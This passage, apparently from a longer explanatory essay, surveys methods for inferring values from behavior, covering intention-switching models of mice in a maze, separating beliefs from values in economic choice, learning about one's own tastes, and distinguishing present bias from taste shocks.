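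The method recovered the true maps and weights from simulated animals that followed its assumptions, but it has no separate noise level. Ashwood and colleagues point out that larger weights make behavior more predictable and smaller weights make it more random, so the weights reflect both values and noise. If a tired animal turns at random more often but wants water as much as before, the method will estimate a lower value for water and everything else.

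*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) models changes in values as jumps rather than gradual drift. In its model, an animal has a small number of fixed reward functions, called intentions, and uses one at a time. The chance of switching to another depends only on the current intention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lets switches depend on where the animal is, and lets rewards depend on where it has recently been. The number of combinations to track grows quickly as more of this history is included. Remembering just two places in a maze of 127 means tracking 16,129 combinations.

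*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of its past inputs, to assign a probability to each intention at every step. Sheng and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. Each time the agent hits a barrier, a hidden counter rises by one, and the chance that the agent gives up and heads back to the start rises by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. The network's probabilities closely followed the hidden counter, which Sheng and colleagues could check because they had written the rule. They had also specified that giving up meant adopting a different goal. But an agent that still wanted to reach the original goal and had concluded that the barriers blocked the way could take the same route back.

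### Mice in a labyrinth

All four research teams tested their methods on the same recordings, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. For seven hours, two groups of ten mice moved freely through a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. One group had restricted access to water outside the maze and could drink from a port at one of the end points. The other group had unrestricted access to water outside the maze, and their maze had no port.

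Sheng and colleagues fitted their model to part of the thirsty mice's recordings and tested how well it predicted the rest. Scores closer to zero are better. The model scored −0.65 with three intentions and −0.87 with one intention, which keeps values constant. Ke and colleagues' method scored −0.73. The three intentions look like seeking water, going home and exploring, and resemble those that Ke and colleagues found.

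These scores are good evidence that the mice did not follow one fixed policy based only on where they were, but not that their values changed, because a model with constant values can score exactly as well. The fitted model has one planner and three reward functions. A second model could keep only the water reward function and use three planners, each of which returns the policy that the original planner produced for one of the three intentions. The same network would switch between these planners. This model gives every move of every mouse the same probability as the fitted model does, so it also scores −0.65, but in it the mice always want water and only the way they pursue it changes. Nobody would propose this model, but that is because of prior beliefs about mice, not because of the recorded moves.

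The score may also overstate how well the recurrent model performs. The network receives the mouse's current move before it assigns probabilities to the intentions, so it can assign more probability to an intention that fits the move it is supposed to explain.

The predictions also don't determine how many intentions the mice have. The score keeps improving with more intentions, from −0.65 with three to −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the gains shrink after that, because the task has two obvious goals and exploration is a natural third, and because Ke and colleagues had also used three. On recordings of people operating a robot arm, the score improved up to six intentions with no sign of leveling off, but Sheng and colleagues reported four because the extra ones were too brief to interpret. These choices are sensible for describing behavior, but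 a count that depends on which intentions researchers can interpret is weak evidence of how many the animal has.

Researchers also haven't settled whether the mice's goals drift or jump. Zhu and colleagues' method predicted the mice's behavior better than Ashwood and colleagues' did, and they conclude that intentions change in steps. But in their simulated test, Zhu and colleagues' method already did better when both methods were limited to one intention, which allowed neither drift nor jumps. They attribute that result to a more accurate way of calculating rewards, which may also explain some of the advantage with real mice. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue that dividing behavior into discrete segments creates artificial boundaries. They model the behavior of mice moving freely in a cage as smoothly changing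 mixtures of components, but still model behavior in the labyrinth as a set of separate strategies. Three of them also worked on Ke and colleagues' switching model, which suggests that the choice between smooth and discrete models depends partly on what researchers want to describe.

Some of the apparent switching may come from the water port itself, which gave water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that had just drunk would gain nothing by staying, even if it was still thirsty. A model that records only the mouse's location has to treat its departure as a loss of interest in water. If the model also recorded the time since the last drink, a constant desire for water could explain why the mouse left and why it came back.

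The best reason to believe that the mice sought water is that the experimenters had made them thirsty, and thirsty animals generally want to drink. Even comparing them with the other group cannot isolate the effect of thirst, because the mice in that group were not thirsty and also had no port to visit.

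## Changed values or changed beliefs

A mouse may stop visiting a water port because it is no longer thirsty or because it has learned that the port is often dry. People's choices also depend on both what they want and what they expect to happen. An observer often cannot tell from a person's choices which of the two changed, even if the observer knows everything else about how that person decides.

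### Probability times value

In the standard economic model, people choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the person assigns to each. In the earlier app example, if a good article is worth v instead of 4 and the user thinks an article is good with probability p, the value gap between article and clip is pv − 1.

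Suppose the noise stays at 1 and there is no default. The choice shares then reveal the product pv, which falls from 2.386 in week 1 to 1.405 in week 10, but they do not reveal p or v. Starting from p = 0.597 and v = 4, the user could have arrived at any of these combinations:

| What happened by week 10 | Believed chance that an article is good (p) | Worth of a good article (v) |
|---|---|---|
| The user grew less hopeful | 0.351 | 4 |
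| The user came to value good articles less | 0.597 | 2.36 |
| The user came to value good articles more but grew much less hopeful | 0.234 | 6 |

In the last row, the user's values and behavior moved in opposite directions. If the user had come to value good articles twice as much but also believed they were half as common, their behavior would not have changed.

Observing more kinds of choices is not enough by itself to separate values from beliefs. Suppose Ann thinks rain has a probability of 1/2 and cares equally about what happens to her in rain and in sunshine. Ben thinks rain has a probability of 2/3 but cares half as much about what happens to him in rain as in sunshine. Both give rain and sunshine equal weight in their decisions, since 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1. If their tastes are otherwise the same, they will make the same choice about every umbrella, picnic and bet. Economists usually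 exclude people like Ben by assuming state-independent utility, which means that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever the weather. This assumption about values selects among explanations that fit the choices equally well, which lets economists infer beliefs from bets.

A similar problem arises when people are unsure what they will want later. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of this uncertainty cannot separate people's possible future tastes from the probabilities they assign to those tastes. Sadowski proposes observing how people's choices between sets of future options vary with external circumstances. This identifies their beliefs uniquely if the circumstances affect the choices enough.

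Even when beliefs and values are identifiable, separating them may take more data than an analyst has. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, tested this on simulated choices. At realistic sample sizes, a wide range of beliefs and utilities remained plausible, with changes in one offsetting changes in the other. Including gambles with stated probabilities, which make utilities identifiable in principle, narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1% when the total number of choices stayed the same.

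### Assuming the beliefs or assuming the rewards

In their survey, Rawat and Rust describe the problem as having too many unknowns. Suppose a person moves among ten situations and has two actions to choose from in each. The person's policy consists of ten numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each situation. The unknowns are 20 rewards and 180 probabilities that describe the person's beliefs about which situation will follow each action.

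Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. An analyst can estimate those probabilities from records, treat them as the person's beliefs, and infer the rewards from the person's choices. The analyst must still restrict the rewards in some way, such as with an anchor action.

The alternative is to assume the rewards are known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues, who studied professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve. They assume that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing it is worth 0. With some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, they can then infer from the choice of serves how servers think each direction affects their chances of winning.

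In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the rewards. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed experiments in which students saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and guessed which cage they came from. The students knew the mix of balls in each cage and the odds of each being chosen, and many of them could earn a bonus for a correct guess. Since the bonus was the same for either cage, a student trying to earn it would name the one that seemed more likely. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, was the best single model of the guesses. But some students gave too much weight to the balls they saw, and others to the initial odds.

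Neither assumption is safe when someone is trying to influence the person, because influence can change either beliefs or values, and each assumption rules out one of these in advance. Suppose the share of good articles in the app stays at 59.7%, but misleading previews lower the user's estimate of it to 35.1%. An analyst who assumes the user's beliefs are correct will keep p at 0.597 and wrongly conclude that the user's values changed, with the worth of a good article falling from 4 to 2.36. If the worth did fall to 2.36, an analyst who assumes it stayed at 4 will wrongly conclude that the user's beliefs changed.

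Experiments on persuasion by language models face the same difficulty. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between people and 19 language models about 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in all. They measured persuasion by how strongly people agreed with a political position, which does not separate beliefs from values. Someone who becomes more supportive of a tax on driving may now expect it to reduce pollution more, or may now care more about pollution. Models persuaded more when they made more factual claims, which suggests that much of the persuasion came from changed beliefs, although facts about pollution can also make people care more about it. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so it would be especially risky here to assume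 that people ended up with correct beliefs.

### Learning what one likes

People can also be unsure of their own tastes. A user who tries long articles for a few weeks and then gives them up may have only discovered tastes they had all along. In that case, their values have not changed, but their choices may look as if they had.

In *Dynamic Random Utility* (2019), Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki study which patterns of choice could distinguish changed values from changed beliefs. In their model, a person has a utility function in each period and always picks the option with the highest utility. The person knows this function but the analyst does not, so the choices look random to the analyst. If one period's utility is related to the next, past choices help predict later ones. For example, someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted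 Democratic in 2016.

The model rules out some behavior even if utility can change in any way from one period to the next. Suppose the app adds a quiz to Monday's menu, and the quiz draws users away from clips but leaves the share choosing articles the same. In the model, the same people pick articles with or without the quiz, so the quiz should not affect what they choose on Tuesday. If it does, seeing an option they rejected has influenced them. This could have changed either their beliefs or their tastes, because they may have learned something about the app from seeing the quiz.

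Frick and colleagues then compare two special cases. With evolving utility, tastes themselves change, and the person knows how likely each change is and plans for it. With gradual learning, as Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, calls it, the person has a fixed taste ũ but does not know it. The utility that guides the person's choices in period t is their best estimate,

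u_t = E[ũ | I_t],

where I_t is what the person knows by then and E is the average over the remaining possibilities. Choices from a single period cannot distinguish the two cases, but choices over several periods sometimes can.

The difference comes from what a learner can expect about their own future estimates. The average of next period's estimate, given what the person knows now, is

E[u_{t+1} | I_t] = E[E[ũ | I_{t+1}] | I_t] = E[ũ | I_t] = u_t.

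The middle step holds because what the person thinks now is the average of what they might think after learning more. A user who expected to think better of articles tomorrow would already have a reason to think better of them today. The person's estimate can rise or fall, but its expected next value equals its current value, which makes it a martingale.

For example, a new user thinks there is a 60% chance that articles are worth 4 to them and a 40% chance that articles are worth nothing, so their estimate is 2.4. An evening of reading goes well 80% of the time if articles are worth 4 to them and 30% of the time if articles are worth nothing. By Bayes's rule, a good evening raises the 60% to 80% and the estimate to 3.2, while a bad evening lowers the probability to 30% and the estimate to 1.2. The user expects a good evening with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the average of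 tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 2.4, the same as today's estimate.

### What gradual learning rules out

Gradual learning rules out one pattern in how people commit to future choices. Suppose the user must decide on Monday what to watch or read that day and on Tuesday. The possible plans are articles on both days, clips on both days, or an article followed by a clip. Frick and colleagues show that a gradual learner never picks the mixed plan, except when plans are tied. If articles look better on Monday, the user expects them to look better on average on Tuesday too, and so prefers articles on both days. Someone who foresees losing interest in articles may choose the mixed plan. So may someone who likes variety, which the model excludes by assuming that Monday's choice does not affect how much the user enjoys Tuesday's.

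The other pattern is that, under gradual learning, if some users pick articles over clips and later face the same two options, at least some of them must pick articles again. If every possible piece of news would have turned them toward clips, they would have preferred clips from the start. Frick and colleagues prove that, when current choices do not affect later options, this pattern is all that gradual learning adds to the predictions of evolving utility.

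This is a weak test because learning alone can make most users switch. Suppose each user in a group prefers articles to clips by 0.1. Each has a 95% chance of learning that clips are better for them by 0.1, and a 5% chance of learning that articles are better by 3.9. After they learn, the average gap is still 0.1 in favor of articles, but 95% of the group will switch to clips. One user's switch is therefore no evidence against gradual learning.

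The share of people choosing articles can also fall when the average estimate stays the same. Under the logit rule with a noise level of 1, a large group in which everyone starts with a gap of 1.386 picks articles 80% of the time. By week 10, half might have learned that articles suit them well, giving them a gap of 4.06, and the others might have learned the opposite, giving them a gap of −1.28. The average gap would still be 1.39, but the first half would pick articles 98% of the time and the second half 22%, or 60% overall. The fall from 80% to 60% could therefore appear in a group of people with fixed tastes and correct expectations. To test for a martingale, an analyst has to compare average utilities, which requires knowing the noise level and how much people differ.

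### When the starting beliefs are wrong

The martingale property applies to averages calculated with the person's own probabilities, but an analyst averages over what actually happens. The two averages agree if the person's prior, the probabilities they start with, is correct.

Suppose the new users in the earlier example each think they have a 60% chance of liking articles, but only 20% of them do. Then only 40% of their first evenings go well, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. After one evening, their average estimate of what articles are worth to them falls from 2.4 to 0.4 × 3.2 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 2.0. As they read more, it approaches the true average of 0.8. An analyst who knew the 20% figure could have predicted this decline, even though nobody's tastes changed.

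A second group could make exactly the same choices because their tastes actually declined. Suppose each member values articles at 2.4 at first. The next day, 40% of them value articles at 3.2 and the rest at 1.2. If their tastes keep matching the first group's estimates, the two groups will behave identically on every later day.

Commitments might still separate the groups. People who foresee a large enough decline in their tastes may commit to an article today and a clip tomorrow, which the overoptimistic learners would not do. But people who do not foresee the decline will refuse that plan too, and so make the same choices as the learners. When behavior drifts in a predictable direction, choices alone may therefore not show whether people were wrong about their fixed tastes or about how their tastes would change.

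A recommender can easily give its users a wrong prior. An app that shows its best articles to new users will lead them to expect too much of later articles, unless they know about this selection and allow for it. Their enthusiasm will then fade as they see more typical articles. An analyst who assumes that the users started with correct beliefs may mistake this disappointment for a change in taste.

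### Comparing beliefs with what happened

An analyst can learn more by also observing the facts that people were uncertain about. In Duraj's model, the analyst sees what people choose from many menus and then which state of the world occurs, such as whether an article turned out to be good.

The method first uses choices to find what people believe. Suppose a user is offered a bet that pays one euro if an article is good. They prefer the bet to a 30% chance of one euro, but prefer a 40% chance to the bet. If a euro is worth the same to them whether or not the article is good, they think the article has between a 30% and a 40% chance of being good. The analyst then checks how often articles are good when people make these choices. If the articles are good 60% of the time, people's beliefs are wrong. More generally, Duraj requires the frequency of each state after a choice to be a weighted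 average of the beliefs that could have led people to make that choice. When this condition fails, the analyst can recover both the mistaken beliefs and the correct probabilities, whether the mistake came from a wrong prior, a misread signal or some other bias.

The result requires several assumptions:

- People maximize expected utility, and an outcome is worth the same to them in every state.
- The menu affects neither the states nor what people privately know and want.
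- The analyst observes many menus and enough choices to know the true frequencies.
- People update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, starting from a possibly wrong prior, and never see something happen that they had considered impossible.

A recommender is likely to violate the assumption about menus. It selects articles using what it knows about the user, so the chance that an article is good may depend on which other articles are on the menu. The menu also gives the user information. An experimenter could avoid these problems by assigning menus and articles at random, but the results might not apply when the recommender makes the selection.

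Duraj also gives a hiring example that shows why variety in the menus matters. Candidates from two groups are equally likely to do a job well, but an employer hires more of one group. The employer may wrongly believe that this group performs better, or may simply prefer it. Here, either cause produces a gap in hiring rates, and both together produce a gap at least as large, other things being equal. But one strong cause could also produce a large gap, so hiring rates alone are not enough to identify the cause. Equal hiring rates rule out both causes only because Duraj assumes that they favor the same group. Otherwise, a false belief could offset a preference.

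Choices between options whose outcomes are certain test tastes more directly. In Duraj's model, a person whose tastes are fixed and known to them should make the same choice between such options every time, apart from ties, however much their beliefs about the world change. The equivalent for the app's user would be a choice between a clip and an article they already know to be good, although their choices also contain noise. If their values stayed the same and they only grew less hopeful, the gap in value between the article and the clip is 4 − 1 = 3, and they will pick the article 95% of the time. If a good article is now worth only 2.36 to them, the gap is 1.36, and they will pick it about 80% of the time.

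This test works when the uncertain fact lies outside the person. If users are unsure of their own tastes, the analyst cannot guarantee that they will enjoy an article or check afterwards whether they judged their tastes correctly. A user who has discovered that even good articles bore them will fail the test in the same way as one whose values changed.

### Fixed tastes that look inconsistent

Learning about tastes can produce stranger behavior when people experience several things at once. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it*, model a consumer whose tastes never change. The consumer observes only the total enjoyment from each bundle of goods, plus some random variation, and has to work out how much each good contributed. To do so, the consumer uses ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line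 to data. With each new bundle,

new estimates = old estimates + weights × surprise,

where the surprise is the actual enjoyment minus the expected enjoyment. The weights depend on which goods the consumer has previously experienced together.

In one of their examples, a consumer has tried each of four goods once alone, and has also tried goods 1 and 2 together, 2 and 3 together, and 3 and 4 together. The consumer then tries good 1 alone again and enjoys it by one unit more than expected. Their formula gives these changes:

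| Good | Change in estimated worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.38 |
| 2 | −0.15 |
| 3 | +0.06 |
| 4 | −0.03 |

If good 1 is better than the consumer thought, it deserves more of the credit for the bundle of goods 1 and 2, and good 2 deserves less. Good 3 then deserves more of the credit for the bundle of goods 2 and 3, so good 4 deserves less for its bundle with good 3. If the consumer's estimate for good 2 was 1.0, it falls to 0.85, and if their estimate for good 3 was 0.9, it rises to 0.96. The consumer now ranks good 3 above good 2, although they tried neither again and their tastes stayed the same.

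An observer who saw a person's preference between two goods flip after an experience with a third could easily conclude that the person's values had changed, or that the person had no settled values at all. Della Lena and colleagues note that their model reproduces the shifting and inconsistent evaluations that psychologists often attribute to people constructing their preferences as they go. Because this is a mathematical result and not an experiment, it shows that learning could cause such reversals but not how often it does.

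In their model, someone who knows the consumer's true tastes can also predict what the consumer will learn. The consumer expects no surprise on average, because their estimates are already their best guesses. The better-informed observer can calculate the expected surprise by multiplying the amount of each good in the bundle by how much the consumer underrates it, and adding up the results. Suppose a user underrates science articles by 0.2 and overrates sports articles by 0.2. A feed of 60% science and 40% sports gives an expected surprise of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the user has previously tried each topic once alone and both once together, this small pleasant surprise will, on average, raise their estimates of both, so they will overrate sports articles even more.

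With equal amounts of science and sports, the errors cancel and the expected surprise is zero. A platform that had data on the user's errors could keep offering such mixtures, so the user's estimates would not move toward the truth on average. The user's choices could then look stable for a long time, and an analyst might mistake the uncorrected errors for settled values.

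## Present bias or changed preferences

On Sunday, a user plans to read a long article on Monday evening, but then watches clips instead. The user may have learned something since Sunday, or may now want something different. Economists often suspect a third cause, present bias, which is extra weight on immediate payoffs. A present-biased person can abandon a plan without any change in values or beliefs, so present bias is part of the planner rather than the reward function.

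### How discounting can break a plan

Models of choice over time usually give later payoffs less weight. With exponential discounting, a payoff t periods away has the weight δ^t, where δ is a number such as 0.9. As two future payoffs come one period closer, both weights grow by the same factor, so the person keeps ranking them in the same order. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting multiplies all future payoffs by a further number, β:

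U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where u₀ is the payoff now, u₁ the payoff one period from now, and so on. If β is 1, this is exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the person is present-biased.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) give an example with δ = 1 and β = 0.5. A healthy option is worth 25 in the period when the person receives it and 200 in the next. An unhealthy option is worth 100 in each period. If the person can have either one now, the healthy option is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. If both are still a period away, β applies to every payoff, and the values are 112.5 and 100. The person therefore plans to have the healthy option but takes the unhealthy one when the time comes, although the payoffs never changed.

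Psychologists often use hyperbolic discounting, in which a payoff t periods away has the weight 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate it with a gym membership and k = 1. The payoffs are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising in the next period, and 30 for the benefit in the period after that. Before buying, the person values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home for 0. After buying, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. A naive person doesn't foresee this and buys the membership but never exercises, while a sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't buy.

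Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. So if a person revises a plan when neither their tastes nor their information has changed, an observer can conclude that they do not discount exponentially. But many experimenters have treated any systematic shift toward immediate pleasures as evidence of present bias, without establishing that tastes and information stayed the same.

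### Snacks a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen asked 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam to choose a snack for a set time the following week. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. A week later, the researchers returned and unexpectedly let the employees choose again. On average, about 50% had chosen a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20% did so on the day.

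*Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) reproduces these averages with imaginary people who have no present bias. Each person has a 20% chance of feeling overfull on the day, which makes the healthy snack worth 5 more to them than the unhealthy one. Otherwise, the unhealthy snack is worth 1 more. These temporary changes in how much an option is worth to a person are called taste shocks.

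Someone who doesn't know in advance how they will feel should plan on the healthy snack, because its expected advantage is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. Suppose 38% of people are in this position and the other 62% already know how they will feel. All of the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack in advance, which makes 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 50%. On the day, only the 20% who feel gorged choose it. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. (The working paper says that 38% switch, but a fifth of the uninformed people feel gorged and keep to their plan.)

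In the real experiment, some people did switch to a healthy snack, though far fewer than switched away from one. A small change to the example allows for this. Suppose 40% of people are uninformed as before, 50% know how they will feel, and the remaining 10% are uninformed but value the healthy snack only 3 more than the unhealthy one when they feel gorged. This last group plans on the unhealthy snack, since 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.2 × 3. The averages are still 50% and 20%, but now 32% switch to the unhealthy snack and 2% switch to the healthy one.

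Appetite affected people's choices in Amsterdam, though a rare but intense craving for fruit is not an obvious explanation for them. Read and van Leeuwen scheduled some choices for late afternoon, when most people were hungry, and others for just after lunch. People who were hungry when they planned chose more unhealthy snacks for the following week than people who had just eaten. This suggests another explanation, that people planned as if their current appetite would last and so misjudged what they would want.

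### Which revisions rule out time consistency

The main theorem, which Strack and Taubinsky published in a journal in 2026, shows how little such experiments can exclude. By a time-consistent person they mean someone who maximizes expected utility, knows the true probabilities of the taste shocks, and plans in advance for what they will on average want later. The analyst knows how the person ranks the options in advance, which rankings they may have later, and how likely each of these is. The theorem has three conditions:

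- The options lie along a line, such as the share of a task to do today.
- Each later ranking is strict and single-peaked, so the person has a favorite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.
- The advance ranking covers every pair of options.

Under these conditions, the data rule out time consistency only if the person ranks some pair of options one way in advance and the opposite way on every later occasion. Preferences between two snacks are always single-peaked, so the theorem applies to them. If the analyst knows only part of the advance ranking, a longer chain of comparisons that contradicts itself can also rule out time consistency.

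Time-consistent preferences can explain any frequency of reversals, unless the person always reverses. Suppose the app's user plans every Sunday to read an article on Monday but watches a clip instead on 99 Mondays out of 100. A time-consistent user could do this if the clip is better by 1 on those 99 Mondays and the article is better by 100 on the other one. The article's expected advantage is then 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01. Rankings show which option a person prefers but not by how much, so the analyst can always assume the rare preference is strong enough to justify the plan. To exclude this explanation, the analyst would have to assume a limit on how much the user could care about an article, which is an assumption about the user's values.

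When the options have no natural order, time consistency is slightly easier to reject. With six different snacks, a person's later rankings might always favor a random draw from three of them over a random draw from the other three, while their advance ranking favored the second draw. That would rule out time consistency even if no single pair of snacks always reversed. But under the logit rule, every option has some chance of ranking first on the day, and Strack and Taubinsky prove that time consistency then always fits the data.

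The researchers know of no experiment on revised plans that meets the theorem's standard for rejection. They still regard the experiments as some evidence of present bias, because systematic revisions usually favor immediate gratification. Taste shocks alone could push plans in either direction, so they are a less likely explanation for revisions that go the same way across many studies. Misjudged appetites could still explain the pattern, because people who plan after a meal may regularly underestimate how hungry they will be.

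### One set of data, many estimates

Strack and Taubinsky also show how hard it is to measure β. In their example, people divide one unit of work between two dates. In advance, they plan to do half on the first date. When that date arrives, they do 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

Doing a share x of the work on the first date costs θ₁x^γ, and doing the rest later costs θ₂(1 − x)^γ. The analyst knows γ, which measures how quickly extra work becomes harder. The taste shocks θ₁ and θ₂ reflect how busy or tired the person is on each date. The advance plan reveals nothing about β, because both dates are still in the future and β applies to both. On the first date, the person chooses x so that

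(γ − 1) × ln(x/(1 − x)) = ln(expected θ₂/θ₁) + ln β.

People may do less than half the work on the first date because they are present-biased, or because they now expect the later date to be easier than the first. To separate these causes, the analyst has to assume what people learned between making the plan and starting work. In the appendix to the published version, Strack and Taubinsky derive a formula for β under each assumption. With these data, the formulas all reduce to

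ln β = −0.2(γ − 1) + 0.125k(γ − 1)²,

where k depends on the assumption. They give the same estimates as the working paper.

| What people learn before starting work | k | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs, which are independent and equally variable | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only the later cost, having known the first | 1 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only the first cost, which says nothing about the later one | −1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
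| The first cost, where a 10% rise signals a rise of about 15% later | 5 | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| The first cost, where a 10% rise signals a rise of about 5% later | −3 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

A β above 1 means extra weight on the future, the opposite of present bias. The estimates differ because the example's shocks are lopsided, with costs usually a little below average and occasionally far above it. If people learn only the later cost, they usually find that it will be below average, which gives them a reason to postpone work even without present bias. If they learn only the first cost, they usually find that the immediate work is easier than average. They should then do more of it, so it takes a stronger present bias to explain why they do less.

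The extreme estimates of β, 8.17 and 0.15, require that a shock of one standard deviation multiply the cost of the first date's work by more than seven. An analyst who could rule out shocks that large would narrow the range considerably. With γ = 2 and independent shocks, all three estimates fall between 0.72 and 0.93, which indicates present bias.

Earlier studies usually made the assumption in the first row. The example's figures roughly match those from an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, in which people scheduled real tasks. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that the experiment's data fit any average β from 0.66 to 1.12, even after they drop the most extreme 20% of individual estimates.

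If stable differences in present bias caused most revisions, the same people would revise their plans in the same way each time. In an experiment on food choice by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, the correlation between people's revisions on two occasions was only 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences explain 4% to 11% of the variation. In the experiment on scheduled tasks, they explain at most 2%. Strack and Taubinsky attribute the rest to taste shocks and new information, though careless choices would also lower these figures.

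### Putting a price on the options

Researchers can measure present bias if people also reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. Strack and Taubinsky call this "pricing out" the options. In their version of the snack experiment, people state, both in advance and on the day, how much money they would give up to get the snack they prefer. The money would come from a payment due later, so β applies to it equally on both occasions.

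Suppose that, when choosing in advance, a person would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, there is a 0.8 probability that they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 0.2 probability that they would pay $5 to get the healthy one. The average value of the healthy snack over the unhealthy one on the day is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20. For a time-consistent person with correct expectations, this average would equal the $1 they would pay in advance, for the same reason that a gradual learner's expected estimate tomorrow equals their estimate today. The $0.80 gap therefore rules out time consistency with correct expectations, even though the person sometimes sticks to the plan.

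The same method can measure β. Augenblick and Rabin asked people how much pay they would need for various amounts of work, with the money always arriving later. When people answer in advance, both the work and the pay are in the future, so β cancels out. When they answer on the day of the work, β reduces only the value of the pay, so a present-biased person asks for 1/β times as much on average. Someone who asks for $8 in advance but an average of $10 on the day for the same work has a β of 0.8.

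These calculations work only if nothing the person learns between the two occasions, including how hungry or tired they are, changes the value of money to them. The analyst must also know how that value rises with the amount, and the person's enjoyment of money must not depend on which snack they eat or how much they work. These assumptions are reasonable for small sums paid well in the future. Work due in a year could replace money as the measure if people learn nothing new about it in the meantime.

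Pricing out shows that a person's valuations shifted in a way that correct expectations and time consistency cannot explain. The cause could still be a lasting change in taste that the person did not foresee. Asking the person to plan again for the following week could help distinguish this from present bias. If present bias caused the drop from $1 to $0.20, the person should again value the healthy snack at about $1 in advance, which they should not do if their tastes changed for good. But a person who repeatedly underestimates how hungry they will be would also return to $1, so this comparison cannot distinguish present bias from that mistake.

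Some analysts look instead for people who choose to restrict their own future options, for example by accepting a penalty if they miss a deadline. A sophisticated person who expects present bias has a reason to do this, but may still refuse in case they fall ill or have an unexpectedly busy week. A naive person sees no need for it, and some people accept such contracts by mistake. In the experiment on scheduled tasks, people who wanted to commit themselves had lower estimates of β, which suggests that some differences in present bias are real and stable. Strack and Taubinsky find that knowing who wants to commit barely narrows the range of β that fits the data, because the taste shocks remain unknown. Interpreting choices over whole menus of options, which a later section covers, also requires assumptions about what people foresee.

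### When preferences change with the date

Many experiments do not wait to see whether people revise their plans. On a single day, they ask people to choose between payments now and in a week, and between payments in four weeks and in five. If someone is less patient about the first pair, the experimenters infer that they will become impatient about the second pair when its time comes. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that this inference depends on an assumption that people's preferences do not change with the date. Halevy distinguishes three properties:

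- Stationarity: on a given day, the choice between a smaller payment and a larger one that comes a week later does not depend on how far away the two payments are.
- Time invariance: the choice between a payment now and a larger one in a week is the same whatever today's date is.
- Time consistency: the choice between payments on two fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a student would take $105 next week over $100 today. If their preferences are stationary, they would also choose today to receive $105 in week 5 over $100 in week 4. If their preferences are time-invariant, then when week 4 arrives they will still prefer $105 the following week to $100 immediately. Their choice in week 4 then matches the one they made in advance, so their preferences are time-consistent.

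Halevy tested all three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, first for payments in weeks 0 and 1 and then for payments in weeks 4 and 5. In week 4, they repeated the second set of choices. For each set, Halevy recorded the amount at which the student switched to the later payment. The 117 students in the main analysis divided as follows.

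| Properties that a student's choices satisfied | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 35% |
| Only time invariance | 12 | 10% |
| Only stationarity | 25 | 21% |
| Only time consistency | 15 | 13% |
| None | 24 | 21% |

The usual account of present bias assumes that tastes stay the same from month to month, and it predicts the pattern in the second row. Only 3 of the 12 students in that row were less patient when the earlier payment was immediate. Of the 61 students who were not time-consistent, 49 also failed time invariance, meaning that their choices between money now and money in a week had changed since week 0. Of the same 61, 37 became less patient as the payments approached, which is not significantly more than half.

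Small random errors could account for some of these changes, because a student who switched at $104 one month and $105 the next counted as having changed. When Halevy allowed for differences of one dollar, the share of time-consistent students rose from 48% to 60%, but 36 of the 47 who remained inconsistent failed time invariance. A second experiment with 59 students, who did not know they would face the same choices again, had similar results.

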